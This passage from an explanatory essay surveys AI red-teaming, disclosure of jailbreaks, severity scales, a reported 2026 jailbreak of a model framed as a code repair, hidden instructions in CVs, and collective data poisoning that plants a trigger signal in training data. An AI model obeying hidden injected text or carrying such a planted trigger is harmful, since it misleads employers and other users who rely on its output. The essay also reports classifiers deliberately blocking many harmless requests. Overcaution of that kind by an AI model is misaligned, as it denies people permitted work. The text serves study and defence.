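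Still, these criticisms are mostly reasons to do red-teaming better. In all six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It can also test claims that no proof covers, such as a promise that an agent will ignore instructions hidden in an e-mail. Serious attempts to break the twelve defences showed that they were weaker than they had seemed.

If the operator acts on the findings, red-teaming also makes attacks take more attempts. This can barely slow a well-equipped attacker but almost completely stop someone the system controls. Suppose fixes reduce the chance that an attempt works from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. An attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance of success then needs about 1,000 attempts instead of 100. A program that sends ten prompts a second can make them in less than two minutes, but a courier who can try ten inputs a week needs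 almost two years instead of ten weeks.

### Whom the findings serve

Red teams usually report their findings to the operator, sometimes also to a government institute, and rarely to the people the system makes decisions about. Their threat models often treat those people as the attackers. For example, when an employer uses an agent to read job applications, testing for prompt injection helps protect the employer from applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

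Whoever designs the test also decides what counts as a failure. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming helps define harm in this way, and calls for doing it with the people most affected. For example, a delivery company might ask its testers to find ways to book shifts too quickly, while couriers might start with the face check that could block them when the app crashed.

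The people an AI system controls are seldom among its testers. Ganguli and colleagues recruited their testers from online job platforms. Of the 115 who answered a survey, about 82 per cent were white, one was Hispanic, and about two thirds had a college degree. Red-teaming can also be unpleasant. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) compares it to content moderation and calls for research on its psychological effects. Ganguli and colleagues, however, found that their testers generally enjoyed the work.

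Feffer and colleagues think it is difficult but possible to involve the people most likely to suffer from a system's mistakes. None of the six cases they examined gave a large group of non-experts an open-ended task, plenty of time and experts to help judge the results. A delivery company could try this by giving couriers test accounts that it can't block, so that they wouldn't lose work if an attempt failed.

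## How are vulnerabilities in AI systems disclosed?

Suppose a courier notices that changing one number in a web address lets him cancel other people's shifts. If he posts this online, his colleagues will learn of the danger, but people who want their shifts will learn how to cancel them. If he tells only the company, it may never fix the flaw. The usual compromise in computer security is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the vulnerability, then publishes it after an agreed time.

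The finder's report names the affected version, lists the steps that trigger the flaw and explains what someone could do with it. The company repeats the steps to confirm the flaw, then releases a fix. Meanwhile the finder keeps the details private until a deadline, traditionally a few months away. Then the details become public, and the vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021, is CVE-2021-44228. Anyone who runs the software can look up that number to check whether their version is vulnerable.

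Because of the deadline, a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure greatly sped up companies' fixes. If a flaw affects several companies, the finder can report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988 and works out fixes and a publication date with all the companies involved (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and EU law requires a disclosure process from software manufacturers and from operators of critical infrastructure.

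### Where trained models don't fit

The flaw in the shift calendar works every time, but a jailbreak may work only once in 20 tries. A company that tries it 20 times then has a 36 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time and rejecting a correct report. Checking a fix takes even more tries. To be 95 per cent confident that the jailbreak now works less than once in 200 tries, the company needs about 600 failures in a row, and even then a reworded version might succeed.

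Version numbers are also less helpful. AI developers mostly run their models on their own servers and can change them without users noticing, so a flaw may disappear before anyone else has confirmed it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is not enough to track down a problem. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has different modes, and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, or leave users to enter the other details in an open text box.

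Correcting the faulty line of code usually removes a flaw in ordinary software, but a trained model has no such line. Its developer has to retrain it or add a filter that recognises the attack, and either may stop some versions of a jailbreak but not others. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6, but AISI still expected to find similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining public techniques. A developer that reports having "fixed" a jailbreak in such a model may have blocked one prompt out of hundreds or a whole family of prompts.

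Jailbreaks also often work on more than one model. CERT/CC can ask which companies use a faulty software component, but two AI developers may share a weakness without sharing any code, and the only way to find out is to try the attack on both developers' models. Products often contain someone else's model without the public knowing, which makes it even harder to list the affected companies. If the finder publishes once the first developer has fixed the flaw, the others may still be exposed.

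Many AI failures involve no attacker, such as when a chatbot gives bad mental-health advice or a hiring program ranks women lower. Longpre and colleagues therefore use the broader word "flaw" for anything that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Foodinho's crashing face check had a flaw in this sense but not a vulnerability. A company's security team may reject reports of such flaws, though there are exceptions, such as Twitter's reward programme for people who found bias in how it cropped pictures.

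### A standard report and somewhere to send it

In 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Anyone who found a flaw would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. If the flaw was in the model's answers, they would also report how often the bad answer appears. A company that knew a jailbreak worked once in 20 tries could then run 100 tests instead of 20, to cut the chance of missing it from 36 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

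Companies would offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken the company's testing rules. They would also accept anonymous reports and pay researchers for finding some flaws that are not security bugs. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The centre would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It could make sure that a company knew about a flaw but could not force the company to fix it.

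Longpre and colleagues have since built part of this. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Reporting one flaw to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme and CERT/CC would require completing at least 30 required fields across four forms. Only Google and CERT/CC asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who receive reports consider this critical for deciding what to fix first.

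Their own tool, also called FLARE-AI, first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine the report's category, such as incident or vulnerability, and which further questions appear. Presumably, the face check would count as an incident without an attacker, and the calendar that accepted bots would count as a vulnerability.

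To report a flaw through FLARE-AI, the finder fills in six required fields and at most 30 in all. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the system the finder named. The finder can download the report without sending it, or pick recipients from dozens of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases and send it to all those picked at once. FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers unless the finder sends the report to someone. It gives no severity score, so each recipient has to decide how serious the flaw is.

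The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. This improved the form, but nobody has measured whether people report more flaws with it or whether companies fix them sooner. Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking an unfixed flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent.

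The list of recipients limits how useful FLARE-AI is to people whose work an AI system manages. A courier could use it to report a faulty face check to an incident database, but the tool is designed to reach those who make AI models or coordinate security, and a delivery company may do neither.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of a leading model within days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to block the hacking skills of Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

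On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken the model. Nolan (2026), citing several media reports, wrote in Fortune that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. The researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. They apparently presented a security test as a repair job. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* gives the reported prompt as "fix this code".

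Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to ensure compliance.

The government cited its national-security powers, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The other publicly known grounds come from news reports. Axios' sources described the parts of the model that Amazon had unlocked as a national-security threat, and Nolan also reports fears about cybersecurity and unauthorised access from China. It is unclear how much each concern influenced the order. Fear of Chinese access might explain why the order was about foreign nationals, since Americans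 could use a jailbreak just as easily.

Anthropic objected publicly the same day. The following claims are all its own:

- The demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all of them already known.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak.
- Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.
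- No developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so withdrawing a model over one would essentially halt all new releases if regulators applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The claim that other models found the same flaws matters most, and outsiders can in principle check it. Techzine reported that even Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, found them, although the tests seem to have been Anthropic's. Techzine also judged the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. The government may have had information that it did not publish. Anthropic's account of this one finding looks plausible on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

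This was far from coordinated disclosure, in which the developer normally gets a written report, confirms the flaw and has time to fix it before anything happens in public. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. But coordinated disclosure also assumes that people can safely keep using the product while the developer works on a fix, because few attackers know about the flaw. If a three-word request was really enough, others could have stumbled on it within days. Whether that justified an immediate shutdown depends on how much harm the unlocked answers could do, which the two sides disagreed about.

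On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide at the beginning of July, almost three weeks after the shutdown. According to The Decoder, Anthropic confirmed that the ban resulted from the Amazon finding. The jailbroken model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code.

Fable 5 came back with more cautious *classifiers*, separate AI programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It wants to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and for now also high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. It wants to allow clearly harmless tasks, such as fixing simple bugs. The remaining group is low-risk work that could still help an attacker, and the classifiers block a large fraction of it as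 a precaution. Anthropic calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests the "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 for each dangerous one. If a wider margin raises the rate of false alarms to 5 per cent, the classifier will block about 50,000 harmless requests and catch at most one more dangerous one. The real rates may be quite different, but the trade-off is the same. Users had complained before the shutdown that the safeguards were too broad.

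The low-risk group includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do this. So part of the fix was to block more requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, including some from people who want to make their own software safer.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no common scale for rating the Amazon finding. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with partner companies for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released a similar framework. The Forum's framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes them as follows.

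| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no better than existing tools or models | similar to the model without any safeguards |
| Capability scope | one action or target only | at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | an expert has to steer it | a novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs great expense, special access or special equipment | anyone can look it up |

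The top two factors measure severity and the bottom two measure likelihood. The framework adds the results into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high the total can go. A developer should still address a jailbreak that scores 0, but its ordinary procedures are enough. The Forum advised against relying on this first version yet and, as Business Standard reported, invited comments until 21 December 2026.

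A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored highly. The same discovery would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Anthropic's five-level scale puts a jailbreak with no capability gain at the lowest level, however easy it is to use.

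On such a scale, the argument about Fable 5 depends on the score for capability gain. The reported prompt was trivial to use and, once the press had printed it, trivial to find, so it would score near the maximum for both. But if other models could find the same vulnerabilities, the capability gain was zero and the finding was merely informational. A framework makes that disagreement easier to identify, but it doesn't settle which models belong in the comparison or who should run the tests. Anthropic also wrote its draft after a dispute in which a low rating would have helped it.

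A bug-bounty programme owned by Mozilla, 0DIN, measures something else. The worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three quantities are the shares of tested vendors, models and forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works, and fidelity is a percentage score for the answers it produces. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80 per cent fidelity, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one vendor and one model, it would score 5.05. So 0DIN rewards a finder for showing that a jailbreak works across vendors and models, even if an attacker could get the same answers elsewhere. 0DIN's score suits a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn, while the Forum's scale is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix first.

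None of these scales would measure much of what matters to people subject to automated decisions. An instruction hidden in a CV gives nobody new hacking skills, so it would score zero for capability gain even if it changed thousands of rankings. Anthropic lists evading bot detection and automating purchases as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers, and the couriers' shift-booking bots did something similar.

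### Where a finder can take a jailbreak

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programme they had for reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic ran *bug bounties*, which pay people for reporting flaws. These covered jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

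| Developer | Way to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | bounty on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | acceptance and an NDA |
| Anthropic | bounty on the same subjects | acceptance and an NDA |
| Anthropic | programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | open to anyone, no NDA, no payment |
| Google DeepMind | thumbs-down button or legal form in the product | no promise of action |
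| SpaceXAI | e-mail address | outside the bounty programme |

In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure. These included one of Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's, but both are for security vulnerabilities. The NDAs apply to the separate bounties for dangerous answers.

The NDAs have a reasonable purpose, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic's bounty also forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks that it has already fixed, unless they get its consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly if it may not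 pay them. Under the older practice, the secrecy ended after a few months, and the finder could tell other affected companies in the meantime.

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has a system for its members to share information about threats, but SpaceXAI is not a member, and outsiders can't see how much members use the system. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors.

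Sometimes a report gets no real answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way of knowing. In ordinary software, researchers can put pressure on a silent company by setting a deadline after which they publish the flaw. That doesn't work for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions would be reckless. Barton-Cooper did say publicly that the jailbreak existed, but without the method nobody else could check his claim.

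Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, depending on the jailbreak, and even a slow fix starts sooner if the developer hears of the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That would be a real incentive, but it is a guess about motives, and an understaffed safety team might also fail to acknowledge reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and would probably benefit from a larger role for independent testers.

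They propose that developers publish how they grade jailbreaks, keep their programmes open all year, and limit NDAs so that finders can describe their work in general terms after a fix. An independent clearing house would later take over the grading and warn all affected developers at once. A red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON conference offers a small precedent for independent judgement. Participants received a description of what the model was supposed to do, had to back their reports with statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

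### What protects the person who looks

Researchers can get into trouble for looking for flaws, even before they have found one to report. Asking a model for forbidden answers violates most developers' usage policies, and the company can close the researcher's account. Some terms of service also prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of these clauses can deter people from looking for flaws, since sending a model thousands of test prompts and saving the answers might count as either one.

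Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, but computer-misuse laws punish people who access a computer without permission, and a researcher may fear that a court would treat a test that the contract forbids as unauthorized access. The risk is probably lower for someone who types odd questions into a public chatbot than for someone who gets into another person's account. But testing an AI agent can also lead to access to other people's data, for example if a hidden instruction makes the agent open a stranger's files.

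Copyright law can forbid people to get around technical locks on software, as section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act does in the United States. The US Copyright Office has granted limited exemptions for research on protected systems. Longpre and colleagues note that the OECD and the EU also promote protection for researchers who follow authorised disclosure procedures. These measures do not give AI researchers a general right to test a system against its owner's wishes.

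In this gap, researchers mostly rely on voluntary safe harbours, which cover only what the company chooses to include. A developer may promise not to sue people who report security vulnerabilities but list jailbreaks as out of scope, leaving it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak has any protection. A promise not to sue also doesn't necessarily stop the company from closing the researcher's account, and it can't bind a prosecutor or another company. This last limit matters for hiring programs, which often combine products from several firms. If an applicant tests one that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI, the software vendor and the employer might each have grounds to object, and a safe harbour from one would leave the other two free to act.

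A bug bounty gives clearer permission because it specifies what participants may test and how, but it is also more selective. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is the most open of those that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, though it covers only one kind of misuse of one model. Anyone can submit a finding, publish it once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and report it to other developers with the same problem.

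These arrangements are designed for researchers, who can usually stop testing if the legal risk seems too high, whereas couriers have to use the app to work. A Foodinho courier who built a booking bot only to demonstrate the flaw in the shift calendar could have lost their account. The courier would have needed a promise from Foodinho itself not to take legal action or cut off their access to work. A safe harbour from the developer of an underlying model would not have helped.

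## Do people under automated decisions already exploit them?

Many workers and job applicants look for weaknesses in these systems without any safe harbour, usually to get better pay or an interview. Several well-known cases come from app-based work in the United States. Most involve a pricing rule rather than a trained model, and often the only evidence that anyone gained is what the workers told reporters.

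### Drivers who switched off together

Ride-hailing apps charge more when many passengers want a ride and few drivers are available. In May 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were creating such shortages themselves. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The software raised the fare because it found no drivers nearby, and the drivers then switched their apps back on and took passengers at the higher price.

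The drivers needed no technical skill to trigger surge pricing. They understood how it worked and knew when each plane would land. One driver said on camera that they went offline five minutes before a plane landed and got surges of $10, $12 and sometimes $19, according to ABC7 News. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) reported Lyft's response that drivers who tampered with surge prices could lose their accounts. Uber claimed that the problem was not widespread and that it had safeguards in other areas. But drivers confirmed that it was happening across the country, according to Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club*.

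The dollar amounts come from one driver's account. Maria Figueroa, a labour researcher at Cornell University, told Salon (2019) that drivers could trigger a surge but that it was hard to prove they did so on purpose. The coordination that makes this exploit work also makes it easier to detect, because a hundred drivers going offline at the same moment every evening leave a much clearer pattern in the logs than one driver who goes offline for two minutes, perhaps to buy coffee.

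### Couriers who declined low offers

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers in Pennsylvania who had spent years comparing notes with other gig workers, noticed that when one driver declined a DoorDash delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to reject any delivery that paid less than $7, more than twice DoorDash's minimum of $3. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

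The tactic depends on nearly everyone taking part. If an offer starts at $3 and rises by 25 cents each time a driver declines, it takes 16 refusals in a row to reach $7. If each driver has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a low offer, the offer reaches $7 only about 19 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent if that chance is 1 per cent.

Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure the effect. DoorDash said drivers were always free to reject orders, but that coordinated refusals slowed deliveries. It gave "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accepted at least 70 per cent of offers, and it didn't show the full tip in advance, which made it harder to tell which offers paid well. The company also kept using bonuses to recruit new drivers, who had no reason to know about the $7 rule. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies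 gig work, said drivers who try to shift an algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end".

Neither of these flaws was hidden for long, if at all. DoorDash presumably raises a declined offer on purpose, because someone has to deliver the food, and surge pricing is meant to bring drivers onto the road. Both mechanisms hurt the company only when workers coordinate. They are also hard to remove, since a company that stopped raising declined offers would leave more orders undelivered.

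### Shoppers who pooled their pay records

In 2020 the grocery-delivery company Shipt replaced its pay formula with one its workers could not see. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the labour group Coworker.org collected workers' pay records to find out what had changed. The first report from the MIT Media Lab covered 94 workers and 3,475 records, and compared what each person earned with what they would have earned under the old formula.

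About 41 per cent of workers were earning less, and their average trip paid 11 per cent less. Across all workers, the new formula paid about $0.99 more per trip, as the MIT Media Lab also reported. Shipt had said that average base pay stayed consistent, which was broadly true but did not show these losses. Payments under the new formula also seemed to be shrinking. *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* notes that the average had fallen by about 15 per cent since the formula reached all workers.

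*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022), the final audit, used data from 140 workers. Almost half had taken an unannounced pay cut, and many had worked shifts that paid less than their state's minimum wage. Unlike the airport surges, these effects were measured, but the workers were volunteers, and those whose pay had dropped may have been more likely to join. Even with a random sample of 94, the 41 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

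Pooling helped because a single worker's records are noisy. The 94 workers contributed about 37 records each. If pay varies by about $5 from one order to the next for unrelated reasons, the average of 37 orders is uncertain by about 80 cents, so a change of $1 could easily be chance. The average of 3,475 orders is uncertain by less than 9 cents. The workers learned how the formula affected their pay and gained evidence for a dispute with the company, but they did not gain a way to get more out of the formula.

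### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants hide text in their CVs that a person won't notice but a program will read. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of roughly 200,000 real CVs, in which about 1 per cent contained hidden text, more than in the preceding period. The true share may be higher, because some hidden text may have gone undetected.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reproduces six examples with the personal details removed. In one, a short instruction to recommend the applicant appears near the top of the page in a colour close to the background. Another applicant copied the job's requirements into invisible text, and a third added a hidden professional certificate. Most of the examples used white text on a white page or other low-contrast text that a person would struggle to notice.

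Only the instructions are prompt injections in the usual sense. According to the study that *ResumeShield* cites, invented qualifications seem to work more reliably, because many hiring systems first sort a CV into fields such as skills and employers and then score the fields. A false certificate fits one of these fields, but an instruction probably doesn't. However, a false certificate could also fool a simple keyword search or a human who didn't check it, so its success is weak evidence of flaws in trained models.

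Neither work shows how many of these applicants got an interview. Controlled experiments suggest that the trick can help, but mostly when the candidates are similar and few of them use it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model ranks ten CVs from 1 to 10 without ties, so one candidate can rise only if others fall. If all ten candidates are equally good, each can expect an average rank of 5.5. One who jumps to first place gains 4.5 places, and the other nine drop to an average of 6. If all ten add equally effective text, each can again expect an average of 5.5.

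Employers could compare the text in a résumé file with the text visible on the page, which would expose white lettering whatever it contained. The subtitle of *ResumeShield* refers to another defence, "channel separation", which generally means keeping an employer's instructions apart from applicants' material. That should make hidden commands less effective, but a lie about a certificate would still look like ordinary information.

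### Photographs that resist recognition

People also try to avoid automated decisions. LowKey, a method from 2021, slightly alters photographs before users post them on social media, so that face recognition fails to match them. The altered photographs are adversarial examples that the people in them make to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) mentions LowKey among documented successes of such techniques.

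But the operator has an advantage because it acts second. A person has to alter a photograph before posting it, and can't change copies that others have already saved. The operator can run a better model on the same pictures years later. It can also use the public tool to alter its own photographs and train a model on them. Some attacks that work on weaker language models fail completely on stronger ones, and newer face recognition may likewise resist older alterations.

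The operator may need only one successful match. If an alteration has a 90 per cent chance of protecting each photograph, and someone has posted 50, the chance that all 50 stay protected is about 0.5 per cent, assuming failures are independent. In practice, a newer model may defeat nearly all the alterations at once, or hardly any.

### When the operator expects people to adapt

An operator that expects people to adapt can choose its rule accordingly. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, describes this as a game. The operator first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features, such as test scores or years of experience. Each person then decides whether to change those features, which they do if

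value of a better decision > cost of the change

The operator wants the rule to give the right answer for people as they were before they changed anything. The operator therefore has to predict how people will respond to a rule and choose the one that works best after they respond.

Suppose a hiring program scores CVs from 0 to 100, and applicants whose real score is 60 or more are qualified. An interview is worth €300 to every applicant, and a CV-editing service can raise a score by one point for €30. If the program accepts everyone who scores at least 60, applicants with real scores between 50 and 60 will pay to get in. The operator can fix this by raising the threshold to 70. Someone at 55 would then have to spend €450, which is more than the interview is worth, while someone at 65 will spend €150 to get in.

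The program now accepts the right people, but many of them have to pay to get in. With 1,000 applicants spread evenly over the scale, about 100 have real scores between 60 and 70. They spend an average of €150 each, or €15,000 in total, without becoming any better qualified. Applicants above 70 pay nothing.

The cost of raising a score also usually differs between applicants. If each point costs some applicants €60, perhaps because they have less free time, a qualified person at 63 would have to spend €420 to get in, and gives up. If each point costs others only €15, an unqualified person at 52 can get in for €270. So a tighter rule hurts honest applicants who don't edit their CVs and qualified people whose editing costs are high, while still letting in some unqualified people whose costs are low.

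*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that under the original paper's assumption about costs, the best rule is always a threshold, as in this example. Without such assumptions, finding the best rule is computationally intractable, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, so an operator with a complicated model can't simply calculate the ideal defence.

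The basic theory also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, which few couriers can do. An operator might therefore prefer to keep the rule secret, a choice that *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines. The theory also treats every change people make as gaming. Someone who learns a new skill to raise their score becomes more qualified, and an operator that makes the score harder to raise may discourage such learning too.

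### What a small group can teach a model

Many operators regularly retrain their models on data from the people they make decisions about, which gives those people another way to influence the system. Hardt and colleagues describe their 2023 work as a reversal of strategic classification, because the people anticipate what the operator will do. In their method, a group agrees to put a common signal in its data, such as an unusual character in a CV, together with the answer it wants the model to learn. After training, anyone who adds the signal should get that answer. Technically, this is data poisoning by the system's own users.

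Let α be the group's share of the data, and ξ the share of ordinary data that happens to contain the signal. If the operator trains the best possible classifier for the data it receives, then

success ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Success is the probability that a randomly chosen person who adds the signal gets the desired answer. Δ measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal favour a different answer. The worst case is Δ = 1.

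If α = 1 per cent, ξ = 0.1 per cent and Δ = 1, then 1,000 of every 100,000 records come from the group, and all of them pair the signal with the desired answer. Only 99 of the other 99,000 records contain the signal. The classifier gives the most common answer for each kind of record, so those 99 can outweigh at most 99 of the group's 1,000 records. The group therefore succeeds at least 90.1 per cent of the time.

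The guarantee depends heavily on how rare the signal is, as this table for Δ = 1 shows.

| Group's share of the data | Signal in 1% of ordinary data | Signal in 0.1% | Signal in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no guarantee | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 81.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

Real classifiers are imperfect, and in 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their analysis that deals with this. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the bound, which allows for an error of ε in how the classifier represents the data. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee in the worked example falls from 90 to 88 per cent.

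A bigger difficulty is that people often can't choose the label that goes with their data. A freelancer can add a character to a CV, but the platform may decide which skills to record as its label. Then only people who already have the desired label can usefully add the character. If every kind of CV has at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying that label, the guarantee for the same 1 per cent group falls to about 21 per cent. The group's share would have to rise to about 7.4 per cent to bring the guarantee back to 90 per cent.

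A group can also try to make a model ignore something, such as the length of a video or a sensitive personal trait. This usually takes many more people. If leaving out that information changes the probability of an answer by one percentage point on average, the group needs almost 17 per cent of the data to guarantee a success rate of at least 90 per cent. The group also needs to know what the model would answer without that information, and can estimate this by pooling its members' data.

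### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 29,783 CVs from a large freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to recognise up to ten computing skills, and kept the rest for testing. The signal was a rarely used small dash after every 20th word. They did more than 2,000 training runs, varying how many CVs contained the signal.

When the group could change both the text and the label, it reliably controlled the model's answer with fewer than 125 CVs, or 0.5 per cent of the training data. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10 per cent of the CVs that already had the target skill. Depending on how common the skill was, that meant roughly 275 CVs for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. The model then usually included the target skill in its list but did not reliably put it first.

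The spacing of the dashes made little difference, as the theory predicts, because the character was rare wherever it appeared. Training the model for longer made the group more successful. The group also did better when the researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones, because this weakened the competing patterns in the data.

These effects were measured on a laboratory copy of the task, where no company was looking for strange dashes or deleting them before training. The model only assigned skills, so the experiment doesn't show that a freelancer would have got more work. The result also applies only if an operator trains on its users' data. Many hiring programs use a language model that another company trained, and a few hundred applicants would have little influence on that model.

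### Rivals and defences

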